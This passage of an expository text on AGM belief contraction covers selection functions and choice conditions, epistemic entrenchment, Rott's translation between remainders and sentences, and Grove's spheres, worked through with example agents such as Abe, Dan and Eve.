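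This relation is also transitive. Suppose the agent selects B from a menu M that contains A, and selects C from a menu N that contains B. When the agent gives up the conjunction of the two corresponding sentences, its menu is the union of M and N. If it selects anything from N on this combined menu, then by Arrow's condition it selects C there too, and since A is also available, C is at least as good as A. The agent must select something from N, because otherwise it would select something from M, and then by Arrow's condition it would select B, which is in N. A similar argument, which also uses Chernoff's condition, shows that the agent always selects exactly the best remainders under this relation.

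Rott also matched two weaker conditions on choice with new postulates. Arló-Costa lists them together with the other two:

| Condition on choice | Requirement | Postulate |
|---|---|---|
| Chernoff (Sen's α) | Options chosen from a large menu are chosen from any smaller menu that includes them | Conjunctive overlap |
| Arrow (Sen's β+) | If the choices from a large menu include anything on a smaller one, they include everything chosen from the smaller one | Conjunctive inclusion |
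| Expansion (another of Sen's conditions) | An option chosen from each of several menus is chosen from the combined menu | K÷(p∧q) ⊆ Cn((K÷p) ∪ (K÷q)) |
| Superset axiom | If everything chosen from a large menu is also chosen from a smaller one, the two menus give the same choices | If q ∈ K÷(p∧q), then K÷(p∧q) ⊆ K÷p |

In a finite language, each match is exact, though the last one assumes Chernoff's condition. Chernoff's condition and expansion together are then equivalent to relational selection. Adding the superset axiom gives agents like Eve, whose strict preferences are transitive but whose ties are not.

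In the two-sentence language, only 25 of the 189 selection functions that satisfy the basic postulates are relational. Nineteen of these also satisfy the superset axiom, and 13 are transitively relational, one for each way to rank three remainders when ties are allowed.

Each remainder corresponds to one world outside [K], so ranking remainders amounts to ranking worlds. *Parallel Belief Contraction via Order Aggregation* (2025) replaces R in the theorem with a complete and transitive ordering of worlds. Abe, for example, ranks w3, where Ms Smith votes against her party's line, above w4, where neither supports the subsidy. The same preference can also be expressed as an ordering of single sentences, called epistemic entrenchment.

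### Is giving up a belief a choice?

Rott later drew a philosophical conclusion from these results. Wheeler, in *Review of Hans Rott's Change, Choice and Inference*, quotes Rott's claim that a reasoner's underlying preferences are "exactly what guarantees that his choice behavior is coherent". These preferences are meant to be independent of context. Rott also argued that the match between the two theories points to a unity of practical and theoretical reason, with practical reason the more basic. Olsson (2003), in *Belief Revision, Rational Choice and the Unity of Reason*, accepts the theorems but denies that this conclusion follows.

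Olsson seems right about this. Selecting the fastest runners in a race also satisfies Chernoff's and Arrow's conditions. Whoever is fastest in a large field is fastest in any smaller field that includes them, yet nobody chooses who is fastest. The conditions hold whenever the selected items are those at the top of a transitive ranking, so contraction's satisfying them does not show that giving up a belief is a practical decision. The claim that agents ought to give up beliefs in ways that satisfy the conditions needs a separate defence.

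### When the menu matters

Sen questioned whether even practical choices should always satisfy Chernoff's condition. A polite guest may take an apple when there are two in the bowl but decline when there is only one, because it would be rude to take the last. The guest isn't irrational, but follows Dan's pattern by choosing an apple from the larger menu and then choosing nothing when the only options are that same apple and nothing.

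Etiquette has no obvious counterpart in belief, but a menu can also carry information. Suppose Dan believes that the party backs the subsidy (p) and that Ms Smith, an MP, will vote for it (q). A party official warns him not to assume p. Dan thinks Ms Smith is loyal to the party, so he gives up both p and q but keeps p↔q. Now suppose the official had instead warned him not to assume p and q together. By mentioning her vote separately, the official suggests that she might break with her party. Dan remembers that she promised to vote for the subsidy, so he keeps q and gives up p. Both responses are sensible, but together they violate both supplementary postulates.

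The natural reply is that the two warnings gave Dan different information. The second warning made party loyalty a worse guide to Ms Smith's vote, which changed his preference between Cn(q) and Cn(p↔q) before he gave anything up. The supplementary postulates compare contractions that start from the same beliefs and the same preferences, so they do not apply across the two cases. Similarly, one could describe the guest as choosing between nothing and the last apple, and taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two.

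Someone who can always redescribe the options could explain away any violation, and the conditions would exclude nothing. In Dan's case, though, the reply depends on a specific piece of information that the model left out. It would fail if the official had said the same thing both times, and without some such difference between the cases, Dan's reversal is still a mistake. The reply does make the postulates hard to test against what people do, since people learn something about why a belief is in doubt from almost any request to give it up.

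Eve is a harder case, because her preferences stay fixed. When she gives up q, she selects both Cn(p) and Cn(p↔q), since her standards disagree about how to rank them. When she gives up p∧q, Cn(q) is also available, and both standards rank it above Cn(p↔q), so she drops Cn(p↔q). She has a good reason to drop it, but doing so violates conjunctive inclusion.

Eve selects whatever no available option beats, which Arló-Costa calls maximizing. The AGM definition requires optimizing, which means selecting only what is at least as good as everything else. Treating her undecided pairs as ties, as a defender of AGM might suggest, would commit Eve to a preference she does not have. If Cn(p) tied with Cn(p↔q), then Cn(q), which is better than Cn(p↔q), would also be better than Cn(p). Rott concedes in a note that choosing by strict preference is intuitively preferable, because optimizing often requires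 the theorist to turn incomparable options into ties.

Maximizers who can compare all their options satisfy Arrow's condition, and therefore conjunctive inclusion. Arló-Costa suspects that maximizing leads away from AGM even for an agent whose preferences form an ordinary ranking with ties, because economists usually describe such an agent with a weaker condition, Sen's β. It says that if two options are both chosen from a small menu and one of them is chosen from a larger menu, then so is the other. But such an agent also satisfies Chernoff's condition, and the two together imply Arrow's. If an option chosen from the larger menu is on the smaller one, then by Chernoff's condition it is chosen there too, and by β everything else chosen from the smaller menu is also chosen from the larger one. Conjunctive inclusion fails for Eve because she cannot compare all her options, and nothing in the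 other seven postulates requires her to.

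## Epistemic entrenchment

The preferences in the last section rank remainders, which are whole sets of beliefs, so the agent has to work out the remainders before it can use the preferences. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Belief Revision*, considers the amount of computation required overwhelming. He and Makinson proposed that the agent rank single sentences instead, and called this ranking epistemic entrenchment.

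The notation p ≤ q means that q is at least as entrenched as p, so the agent gives up p at least as readily as q. If p ≤ q but not q ≤ p, then p is strictly less entrenched than q, written p < q. If both hold, p and q are equally entrenched. Each ranking is relative to a belief set K, and an agent with different beliefs may rank the same sentences differently. The ranking assigns no numbers to sentences. Gärdenfors wanted to show that very little structure beyond logic is enough to determine every contraction. He thought of more entrenched beliefs as those that matter more in planning, scientific investigation and reasoning in general, but his postulates constrain only the ranking's form.

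### The five postulates

Gärdenfors and Makinson's postulates apply to all sentences p, q and r.

1. *Transitivity*: if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r. Without this, the ranking could go round in a circle, and the agent might have no least entrenched belief to give up.
2. *Dominance*: if p implies q, then p ≤ q. An agent can give up p and keep q, but it cannot give up q and keep p, because its beliefs are closed under consequence. Giving up p is therefore the smaller change.
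3. *Conjunctiveness*: p ≤ p∧q or q ≤ p∧q. An agent can only give up p∧q by giving up p or q, so p∧q cannot be easier to give up than both of them.
4. *Minimality*: if K is consistent, then p is not in K if and only if p ≤ r for every r. The sentences at the bottom of the ranking are those the agent does not believe.
5. *Maximality*: if r ≤ p for every r, then p is a logical truth. Logical truths are at the top anyway, by dominance, since every sentence implies them. Maximality keeps everything else below them, so that the agent could give up any other belief.

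Minimality is mostly a matter of convenience. Lindström and Rabinowicz (1991) point out in *Epistemic Entrenchment with Incomparabilities and Relational Belief Revision* that the intuitive idea of entrenchment applies only to sentences the agent accepts. Minimality extends the ranking to the whole language by putting all other sentences at the bottom.

The first three postulates together imply that the agent can compare any two sentences, though no postulate states this directly. By conjunctiveness, either p ≤ p∧q or q ≤ p∧q. Since p∧q implies both p and q, dominance gives p∧q ≤ p and p∧q ≤ q. If p ≤ p∧q, then p ≤ p∧q ≤ q, so p ≤ q by transitivity. If q ≤ p∧q, then q ≤ p∧q ≤ p, so q ≤ p.

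It also follows that a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched conjunct. Suppose p ≤ q. Dominance gives p∧q ≤ p, so we only need to show p ≤ p∧q. Conjunctiveness gives either p ≤ p∧q or q ≤ p∧q. In the second case, p ≤ q ≤ p∧q, so p ≤ p∧q by transitivity.

This makes entrenchment very different from probability. Someone who is 90% confident in each of two independent claims should be only 81% confident in their conjunction, but the conjunction can be as entrenched as either claim. Lindström and Rabinowicz keep a weaker version of the principle for conjunctions and note that even this version would be absurd if ≤ compared probabilities.

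Disjunctions have no matching principle. Gärdenfors adopted one in an earlier paper, requiring p∨q to tie with p or with q, but Rott (1991) showed in *Two Methods of Constructing Contractions and Revisions of Knowledge Systems* that this was a mistake. Let p and q be any two sentences less entrenched than the logical truths. The disjunction of p∨q and p↔q is a logical truth, so by the principle one of them must be as entrenched as the logical truths. It cannot be p∨q, which ties with p or q, so it must be p↔q. By maximality, p↔q is then itself a logical truth, so any two sentences less entrenched than the logical truths would be logically equivalent. So p∨q must sometimes be more entrenched than both p and q, and the rule for contraction depends on such cases.

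### Abe's ordering

Abe believes that the party backs the subsidy (p) and that Ms Smith will vote for it (q). To rank his eight beliefs, he only has to rank three of them. Apart from the logical truths, the weakest sentences in K are q→p, p→q and p∨q, each of which is false in exactly one world. All his other beliefs, except the logical truths, are conjunctions of these:

- p is equivalent to (p∨q)∧(q→p).
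- q is equivalent to (p∨q)∧(p→q).
- p↔q is equivalent to (p→q)∧(q→p).
- p∧q is equivalent to the conjunction of all three.

Since a conjunction ties with its least entrenched conjunct, the positions of the three weakest sentences determine the rest.

Abe trusts Ms Smith's promise to vote for the subsidy more than he trusts her loyalty to the party. He therefore gives up q→p most readily, because he can easily imagine her voting for a subsidy that the party does not back. Suppose that p→q comes next and that he is most reluctant to give up p∨q, since he finds it hardest to believe that neither the party nor Ms Smith supports the subsidy. His full ordering is then:

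| Level | Sentences | Least entrenched conjunct |
|---|---|---|
| Top | ⊤ | – |
| 3 | p∨q | p∨q |
| 2 | q, p→q | p→q |
| 1 | p∧q, p, p↔q, q→p | q→p |

Sentences that Abe does not believe, such as ¬p, are below level 1.

### From an ordering to a contraction

Gärdenfors and Makinson's rule for contraction is:

*If p is not a logical truth, a belief q in K survives in K÷p if and only if p < p∨q.*

If p is a logical truth, K÷p is K, as before.

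The rule compares p with p∨q, although one might expect it to compare p with q. Gärdenfors himself calls this comparison "somewhat counterintuitive", and Rott calls the definition "not easy to grasp", but there is a good reason for the disjunction.

If q is in K, then K÷p always contains p→q, as shown in the section on selection functions. So q is in K÷p exactly when p∨q is, because q implies p∨q, and p∨q and p→q together imply q.

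When an agent gives up p, whether it also gives up p∨q depends on how entrenched the two sentences are. Since p is equivalent to p∧(p∨q), giving up p means giving up this conjunction, and so at least one of its conjuncts. By dominance, p is never more entrenched than p∨q (p ≤ p∨q). If p < p∨q, the agent gives up p and keeps p∨q. If they are equally entrenched, the ordering does not favour p∨q, and the agent gives up both.

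The first step of this argument assumes recovery, since the conditionals p→q all survive only if adding p would bring back every original belief. Rott and Pagnucco (1997), in *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)*, raise the same objection to Gärdenfors and Makinson's own argument for the rule. Anyone who rejects recovery can use a simpler rule that compares p with q directly.

Suppose Abe gives up p, which is at level 1. By the rule, he keeps a belief x if p∨x is above level 1.

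| Belief x | p∨x is equivalent to | Level of p∨x | Does x survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p∧q | p | 1 | No |
| p | p | 1 | No |
| p↔q | q→p | 1 | No |
| q→p | q→p | 1 | No |
| q | p∨q | 3 | Yes |
| p∨q | p∨q | 3 | Yes |
| p→q | ⊤ | Top | Yes |
| ⊤ | ⊤ | Top | Yes |

The four surviving beliefs make up Cn(q), so Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for the subsidy.

Now suppose he gives up q, which is at level 2. He keeps p and p∨q, because the disjunction of q with either is equivalent to p∨q, which is at level 3. He also keeps q→p, because q∨(q→p) is a logical truth. He loses q and p∧q, because the disjunction of q with either is equivalent to q. He also loses p→q and p↔q, because the disjunction of q with either is equivalent to p→q, which is also at level 2. The result is Cn(p).

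Abe has therefore kept p even though it is less entrenched than q, the belief he set out to remove. Since q→p survives, he could have lost p only by also losing p∨q, his most entrenched belief apart from the logical truths. If he had compared p directly with q, he would have stopped believing that the party backs the subsidy because of a doubt about how one MP will vote.

His other contractions follow in the same way. Giving up p∧q, p↔q or q→p leaves Cn(q), giving up p→q leaves Cn(p), and giving up p∨q leaves Cn(p↔q).

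### What ties do

Abe's ordering never leaves him undecided between two remainders in this small language. If we add the sentence r, "it will rain on the day of the vote", his ordering needs ties, because he has no opinion about the weather.

Since p is equivalent to (p∨r)∧(p∨¬r), at least one of these two disjunctions must be exactly as entrenched as p. When Abe gives up p, he also loses any of them that is only as entrenched as p. If one were more entrenched than p, he would keep it, and on learning ¬p he would form an opinion about the weather, just as he would if he selected a single remainder. He avoids this only if both disjunctions are exactly as entrenched as p, so that he loses both.

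Rott and Pagnucco use the same pair of disjunctions to show why an entrenchment-based contraction need not be a remainder. Every remainder of K by p contains p∨r or p∨¬r, while Abe's result contains neither. Ties in entrenchment therefore have the same effect as selecting more than one remainder.

### From a contraction to an ordering

It is also possible to go in the other direction, and work out how an agent ranks its beliefs from what it gives up. The rule for this is:

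*p ≤ q if and only if p is not in K÷(p∧q), or p∧q is a logical truth.*

An agent that gives up p∧q must also give up p or q. Rott says that if it gives up p, then p was not more firmly entrenched than q. The two are equally entrenched if the agent gives up both, or if both are logical truths, which it cannot give up.

An observer who knows only what Abe gives up in each case can reconstruct his whole ranking of beliefs. When Abe gives up p∧q, he keeps q and loses p, so p < q. The conjunction of q and p∨q is equivalent to q, and giving up q leaves Abe with Cn(p), which contains p∨q but not q, so q < p∨q. The conjunction of q and p→q is also equivalent to q, and Cn(p) contains neither of them, so q ties with p→q.

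The rule also shows why no entrenchment ordering can represent the choices of Dan, who keeps q when he gives up p∧q but loses it when he gives up p. His first contraction gives p < q. His second leaves Cn(p↔q), which contains neither p nor p∨q. Since p is equivalent to p∧(p∨q), the rule ranks p and p∨q equally, so p∨q ≤ p. Dominance gives q ≤ p∨q. Transitivity would then give q ≤ p, which contradicts p < q.

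Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that every ordering that satisfies their five postulates produces a contraction that satisfies the six basic AGM postulates and the two supplementary ones. Conversely, every contraction that satisfies those eight postulates produces an ordering that satisfies the five. Applying one rule and then the other returns the original ordering or contraction.

To see this, start with an ordering, and let p be a belief in K such that p∧q is not a logical truth. By the contraction rule, p survives the removal of p∧q if and only if p∧q < (p∧q)∨p. The right-hand side is equivalent to p, so the agent loses p exactly when p ≤ p∧q. This holds exactly when p ≤ q, because a conjunction ties with its less entrenched conjunct. The reverse rule therefore gives back the original ordering. (If p is not in K, then p ≤ q by minimality, and the reverse rule agrees.)

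If the starting point is a contraction instead, the reverse rule gives p < p∨q exactly when p∨q remains after p is removed. By the argument for the disjunction, q remains in exactly the same cases, so the contraction rule gives back the original contraction.

### Does anyone have a complete ordering?

The five postulates require that an agent can compare any two sentences, however unrelated. Doyle (1991), in *Rational Belief Revision*, objects that most of the knowledge in AI systems is too incomplete and ambiguous to supply such an ordering. We might prefer one belief to another because it is more specific, more probable, more recent or from a better authority. Each criterion leaves many pairs unranked, and the criteria can conflict. Doyle's example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Someone who believes that Quakers are pacifists and that Republicans are not cannot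 decide about Nixon by preferring the more specific rule, because neither rule is more specific.

The size of the ordering is also a problem. Abe only had to rank three sentences, and Gärdenfors and Makinson showed that this shortcut works more generally. But Doyle points out that the number of sentences to rank can still grow exponentially with the number of basic sentences. An agent with settled opinions on 20 independent yes-or-no questions would have to rank 1,048,575 sentences. Dominance also requires the agent to know which sentences imply which, and in richer languages than this one, no procedure can always determine that.

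A defender of AGM could reply that the agent does not need to have the ordering in mind, because the reverse rule extracts a complete ordering from any contraction that satisfies the eight postulates. This is a good reply to the claim that agents don't consult such orderings, but a more precise objection remains. If some rational agents cannot compare all their beliefs, then at least one of the eight postulates is too strong.

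Eve is an agent of this kind. She judges remainders by simplicity and by coherence, and each standard gives her a complete entrenchment ordering:

| Level | Simplicity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | p∨q | p→q |
| 2 | p, q→p | q, p∨q |
| 1 | p∧q, q, p↔q, p→q | p∧q, p, p↔q, q→p |

Simplicity makes p more entrenched than q, and coherence makes q more entrenched than p.

### Keeping what survives under every ordering

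Under the cautious policy, Eve counts one sentence as less entrenched than another only if both standards rank it lower, and she uses the contraction rule as before. As a result, she keeps a belief only if it survives under both orderings.

When she gives up p, both orderings leave Cn(q), so she keeps Cn(q). When she gives up q, simplicity leaves Cn(p) and coherence leaves Cn(p↔q), so she keeps their intersection, Cn(q→p). When she gives up p∧q, simplicity leaves Cn(p) and coherence leaves Cn(q), so she keeps Cn(p∨q). These are the same contractions as in the last section.

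This policy can violate only one of the eight postulates, conjunctive inclusion, as it does for Eve. Each complete ordering yields a contraction that satisfies all eight, and the intersection of these contractions still satisfies the six basic postulates. It also satisfies conjunctive overlap, because a belief that survives removing p and removing q under every ordering also survives removing p∧q under every ordering.

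The reverse rule, applied to Eve's contractions, ranks p and q as tied, because she loses both when she gives up p∧q. It also ranks q as tied with p∨q, but p strictly below p∨q. This ranking compares every pair of sentences, but it isn't transitive. To represent Eve, a theorist must therefore give up either transitivity or the assumption that two sentences are tied whenever neither is preferred to the other.

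Rott's generalized entrenchment starts from the strict relation, where p < q means that an agent who had to give up p or q would give up p and keep q. It does not count p and q as tied just because neither p < q nor q < p holds. Rott also drops minimality and maximality. Without maximality, an agent can rank an ordinary belief as highly as the logical truths and refuse to give it up, so contraction may violate success as well as conjunctive inclusion.

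Selection functions could match just the six basic postulates from the start, but for a long time nobody could weaken entrenchment enough to do the same. Rott solved this problem in *Basic entrenchment* (2003).

### Allowing more than one outcome

Lindström and Rabinowicz instead keep the relation ≤ and allow it to be incomplete. They retain four of Gärdenfors and Makinson's five postulates and replace conjunctiveness with conjunctive closure, which says that if p ≤ q and p ≤ r, then p ≤ q∧r. To give up q∧r, an agent must give up q or r, and it gives up p at least as readily as either. If we also require any two sentences to be comparable, we get back all five postulates.

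In this system, the conjunction of two incomparable beliefs is strictly less entrenched than either belief. For Eve, p ≤ q holds only if it holds by both simplicity and coherence. These standards rank p and q in opposite orders, so p and q are incomparable for her. Both standards give p∧q ≤ p and p∧q ≤ q, but p ≤ p∧q fails by simplicity and q ≤ p∧q fails by coherence, so p∧q < p and p∧q < q.

The usual contraction rule does not work with this ordering, because under it Eve would keep both p and q when she gives up p∧q, and together they imply p∧q. Lindström and Rabinowicz therefore define revision using fallbacks. A fallback is a set of sentences that contains the conjunction of any two of its members and everything at least as entrenched as any member. To revise by a sentence, the agent retreats to a largest fallback that does not contain the sentence's negation, and then adds the sentence.

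A complete ordering makes the fallbacks nested, so there is only one largest fallback to choose, but an incomplete ordering may leave several. Suppose Eve learns that p and q are not both true. Her largest fallbacks without p∧q are Cn(p) and Cn(q). She can keep p and conclude that the party backs the subsidy but Ms Smith will vote against her party's line, or keep q and conclude that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy without the party's backing. Both revisions are acceptable, and the ordering does not determine which one she makes.

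This approach gives up the assumption that each revision has a unique result. Lindström and Rabinowicz's axioms for revision become equivalent to Gärdenfors's eight revision postulates if we add that assumption. Lindström and Rabinowicz set upper and lower limits on what a contraction may keep rather than defining contraction in the same way, partly because they reject recovery.

Doyle also objects to requiring a unique result, because an agent who gives up the conjunction of two tied beliefs must then lose both and can't pick one to keep. Lindström and Rabinowicz's account doesn't solve this problem, because a fallback that contains one of two tied beliefs must contain the other. Their agent can choose which belief to keep if it cannot compare them, but must give up both if it considers them equally entrenched. This seems backwards, since an arbitrary choice is easier to justify between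 equally good options than between options the agent doesn't know how to compare.

They also prove that every incomplete ordering of their kind consists of the comparisons shared by some family of complete orderings, an idea they credit to Rott. But they doubt that the family describes the agent better than the incomplete ordering does. They ask whether an agent with several orderings is supposed to vacillate between them and, if its state is merely indeterminate, why we should not just say that it has one incomplete ordering. In Eve's case, the family has a clear meaning, because each ordering represents one of her standards. It also contains more information than the incomplete ordering, since different families can share the same comparisons.

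Incomplete orderings answer only part of Doyle's objection. They spare Eve from deciding how to weigh simplicity against coherence. This matters because Doyle proved that no method of combining partial preferences satisfies all the conditions he considers rational. But dominance still applies, so she has to know which of her beliefs imply which. If she follows the cautious policy, each further standard she adopts can only reduce what she keeps. With enough conflicting standards, she would keep no more than if she selected every remainder.

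## Why selection and entrenchment give the same contractions

Abe could decide what to give up in either of two ways. He could rank remainders and keep what the best ones have in common, or he could rank single sentences and keep a belief q when p < p∨q. The two methods are equivalent:

*The contractions based on epistemic entrenchment are exactly the transitively relational partial meet contractions.*

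Rankings of remainders and rankings of sentences give the same contractions because, by two earlier theorems, each kind of ranking gives exactly the operations that satisfy the eight AGM postulates. But the theorems do not show which ranking of remainders corresponds to which ranking of sentences. That requires a direct translation between the two. Gärdenfors proposed one in 1984, but it failed.

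### Gärdenfors's first translation

The 1984 translation compared remainders by the sentences they contain. Rott gives its two rules:

- *From remainders to sentences*: q is at least as entrenched as p if, for every remainder that contains p, some remainder at least as good contains q.
- *From sentences to remainders*: N is at least as good as M if M contains a sentence that is no more entrenched than any sentence in N.

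The second rule ranks each remainder by its least entrenched member. Rott found this suspicious, and Abe's ordering shows why. It puts q→p and p at level 1, p→q and q at level 2, and p∨q at level 3. When Abe gives up q, his only options are Cn(p) and Cn(p↔q). They tie because both contain q→p, which is at the lowest level. He would have to select both and would lose p, which he keeps under the entrenchment rule.

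The same thing happens with other orderings. In a finite language, at least one of the least entrenched beliefs is false in only one world, so every remainder except the one for that world contains it. The rule can therefore rank one remainder above the rest, but it ranks all the others equally.

The first rule also fails. Abe's favourite remainder, Cn(q), contains both q and the logical truths, so the rule would make q as entrenched as a logical truth, even though Abe can give up q.

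Gärdenfors had correctly proved from his own postulates that his two rules reverse each other when the belief set is finite. Those postulates included disjunctiveness, which says that p∨q ≤ p or p∨q ≤ q, in place of conjunctiveness. Rott proved that if an ordering satisfies disjunctiveness as well as transitivity, dominance and conjunctiveness, then all sentences less entrenched than the logical truths are equally entrenched.

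To prove this, let p and q be ordinary. As the last section showed, disjunctiveness then makes p↔q as entrenched as the logical truths. Since p↔q implies p∨¬q, p∨¬q is equally entrenched. Now p is equivalent to (p∨q)∧(p∨¬q), and a conjunction ties with its less entrenched conjunct. Because p is ordinary, it is less entrenched than p∨¬q, so it ties with p∨q. By the same argument, q ties with p∨q, so p and q tie.

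Rott adds that an agent has good reason to keep the top-ranked sentences for as long as possible. But an agent that gives up p and keeps p↔q must also give up q. Since this holds for any two ordinary beliefs, an agent that doubted one factual belief would have to give up all of them.

Chen (2026) repeats the mistake in *ZX-Calculus*, deriving disjunctiveness from transitivity, dominance and conjunctiveness, then using it to prove a postulate for revision. Abe's ordering is a counterexample, because it satisfies all three conditions but puts p∨q above both p and q. Chen's proof applies conjunctiveness to the pair p∨q and q. Their conjunction is equivalent to q, so conjunctiveness holds however entrenched p∨q is and sets no upper limit on it.

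### Comparing what is missing

Rott's own translation compares remainders by the sentences they lack. As before, M R N means that N is at least as good as M:

*M R N if and only if, for every sentence missing from N, some sentence missing from M is at least as entrenched.*

In a finite language, this means that a remainder is better the less entrenched its most entrenched missing belief is. Abe's three remainders compare as follows:

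| Remainder | Beliefs missing from it | Most entrenched of these | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cn(q) | p∧q, p, p↔q, q→p | all four | 1 |
| Cn(p) | p∧q, q, p↔q, p→q | q and p→q | 2 |
| Cn(p↔q) | p∧q, p, q, p∨q | p∨q | 3 |

Abe therefore prefers Cn(q) to Cn(p), and Cn(p) to Cn(p↔q). When he gives up p, he can choose between Cn(q) and Cn(p↔q), and he selects Cn(q). When he gives up q, he can choose between Cn(p) and Cn(p↔q), and he selects Cn(p). His entrenchment ordering produced the same contractions.

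The table also shows that ranking q→p, p→q and p∨q, which was all Abe had to do, is the same task as ranking the three remainders. Each remainder lacks exactly one of these sentences. Every other belief the remainder lacks implies that sentence, so by dominance none of those beliefs is more entrenched than the sentence.

The rule for the opposite direction is:

*p ≤ q if and only if, for every remainder that lacks q, some remainder at least as good lacks p.*

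A belief is easy to give up if the agent can lose it and keep a good remainder. Abe can lose p and keep his favourite, Cn(q). If he loses q, his best remainder is Cn(p), and if he loses p∨q, he is left with Cn(p↔q). This gives p < q < p∨q, as before. Every remainder contains the logical truths, so they are at the top. K also counts as a remainder here, because it is the only remainder for any sentence that Abe does not believe. It is better than all the others, so those sentences are at the bottom.

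### Four theorems

For the translation to work, Rott has to extend R from remainders to all sets of sentences and impose some further conditions on it. For example, a set must be at least as good as any of its subsets, and the intersection of two sets must be as good as one of them. The second condition is the counterpart of conjunctiveness. Rott then proves four theorems:

1. If we turn an entrenchment ordering into a preference and back again, we get the original ordering.
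2. If we turn a preference into an entrenchment ordering and back again, we get the original preference between belief sets, provided that K is finite (in the sense that it contains only finitely many sentences that are not equivalent to each other).
3. A preference produces the same contraction as the entrenchment ordering derived from it.
4. An entrenchment ordering produces the same contraction as the preference derived from it.

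The first two theorems correspond to results in Gärdenfors's 1984 paper, and the last two are new.

The third theorem has a short proof. Let p and r be beliefs in K, with p not a logical truth. Under the entrenchment rule, giving up p makes the agent lose r if and only if p∨r ≤ p. By the translation, this means that for every remainder that lacks p, some remainder at least as good lacks p∨r.

Each remainder other than K consists of the beliefs that are true in K's worlds and in one further world. It lacks p∨r exactly when p and r are both false in that further world, which is exactly when it lacks both p and r. So the agent loses r if and only if, for every remainder that lacks p, some remainder at least as good lacks both p and r. If this condition holds, some remainder that lacks both p and r is at least as good as the best remainders of K by p, so it is also one of the best. Conversely,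 if one of the best lacks r, it is at least as good as every remainder that lacks p, so the condition holds. The agent therefore loses r exactly when one of the selected remainders lacks r, which is also when partial meet contraction removes r.

The fourth theorem follows from the first and third. By the third theorem, the preference derived from an entrenchment ordering produces the same contraction as the entrenchment ordering derived from that preference. By the first theorem, the derived ordering is the same as the original one.

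The second theorem fails for some infinite belief sets because a preference can contain distinctions that no sentence expresses. Suppose the language has infinitely many basic sentences, and an agent ranks K first, one remainder last, and all the other remainders tied in between. Any belief missing from one remainder is then also missing from others (see the section on selection functions), so all the agent's beliefs except the logical truths are equally entrenched. Translating back produces a tie between all the remainders except K, which loses the original distinction. By the third theorem, however, this distinction never affected what the agent gave up.

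### Grove's spheres

Since remainders match worlds, we can picture both orderings more simply as possible worlds arranged in spheres. Grove (1988), in *Two modellings for theory change*, adapted this picture from the philosopher David Lewis, who put the actual world at the centre to analyse sentences of the form "if p were true, q would be true". Grove instead put [K], the worlds the agent considers possible, at the centre.

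A system of spheres is a collection of sets of worlds. Fermé, Garapa and colleagues (2024), in *Relevance, recovery and recuperation*, state Grove's four conditions:

- Of any two spheres, one includes the other.
- The smallest sphere is [K].
- The largest sphere is the set of all worlds.
- If a sentence is true in any world, there is a smallest sphere that contains a world where it is true.

Worlds in smaller spheres are more plausible. As Rott and Pagnucco explain, the agent believes that the actual world is in [K], but if that is wrong, it considers the worlds in the next sphere the most likely alternatives. To give up p, the agent finds the smallest sphere that contains a world where p is false, and adds to [K] all the worlds in that sphere where p is false. Its new beliefs are the sentences true in every world in the resulting set.

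By Grove's theorem, the contractions produced in this way are exactly those that satisfy all eight AGM postulates. Makinson's review of Grove's paper identifies the one-to-one match between remainders and worlds as the key to translating partial meet contraction into spheres. Part of Grove's proof was faulty, and *On An Error In Grove's Proof* gives two ways to repair it. The error does not matter in a finite language, where for every set of worlds there is a sentence true in exactly those worlds.

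Abe's ordering puts the four worlds at these distances:

| World | Distance | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | 0 | The party backs the subsidy and Ms Smith votes for it |
| w3 | 1 | Only Ms Smith supports it |
| w2 | 2 | Only the party supports it |
| w4 | 3 | Neither supports it |

His spheres are {w1}, {w1, w3}, {w1, w2, w3} and the set of all four worlds.

The entrenchment of a sentence is the distance of the nearest world where it is false. The nearest world where p is false is w3, so p is at level 1. The nearest world where q is false is w2, so q is at level 2. The disjunction p∨q is false only in w4, so it is at level 3. Sentences that Abe does not believe are false in w1, which is at distance 0, so they are at level 0. Logical truths are false in no world, so they are above all other sentences.

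In this picture, a conjunction is false wherever either conjunct is false, so the nearest world where it is false is the nearest world where either conjunct is false. A disjunction is false only where both disjuncts are false, and the nearest such world may be farther away than both the nearest world where the first disjunct is false and the nearest world where the second is false. Gärdenfors's disjunctiveness condition ruled this out. In Abe's case, q is true in the nearest world where p is false, and p is true in the nearest world where q is false, so p∨q is true in both worlds.

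In terms of worlds, the contraction rule p < p∨q means that the nearest world where p is false is nearer than any world where both p and q are false. So q is true in all the nearest worlds where p is false, and adding those worlds does not remove q.

When Abe gives up p, he adds w3 and ends up with {w1, w3}. The sentences true in both worlds are those in Cn(q). When he gives up q, he adds w2 and ends up with {w1, w2}, which gives Cn(p). He does not add w3, although it is nearer than w2, because q is true in w3. The nearness of w3 makes p less entrenched than q, but he keeps p when he gives up q because he does not add w3.

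Only the order of the distances matters, so Abe would make the same contractions if w4 were at distance 100. Almeida and Casals list entrenchment, spheres and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's ordinal conditional functions as ways to represent the preferences behind a selection function. Spohn's functions measure degrees of disbelief numerically, but a single contraction depends only on the order they give the worlds.

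Worlds can also be ordered in languages richer than Abe's. *Constructive Preference Relations* (2026) uses a theorem by Santos that applies to a broad class of logics with the usual connectives. In these logics, every contraction that satisfies the eight postulates can be represented by preferences over complete consistent theories. One of them is linear temporal logic, whose sentences describe how things change over time. There, sequences of states that eventually repeat forever replace Abe's four worlds.

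### What would be true if p were false?

Lewis designed spheres for conditionals, and a more recent result expresses contraction in terms of conditionals again. Bonanno (2023), in *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals*, proposes that an agent who gives up p should keep r if and only if:

1. the agent believes r, and
2. the agent believes that if p were false, r would be true.

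For the conditional in the second clause, Bonanno uses the account developed by Lewis and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, on which the conditional is true in a world if r is true in all the closest worlds to it where p is false. The → of classical logic would not work, because Abe believes ¬p→p, which is equivalent to p, so he would keep p even when he was meant to give it up. Bonanno measures closeness separately from each world the agent considers possible, whereas Grove measures it from all of them together. This makes no difference for Abe, who considers only one world possible. Bonanno proves that, under certain conditions on which worlds count as closest, the rule produces exactly the AGM contractions.

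Abe believes that if the party did not back the subsidy, Ms Smith would still vote for it, so he keeps q when he gives up p. He also believes that if she did not vote for it, the party would still back it, so he keeps p when he gives up q.

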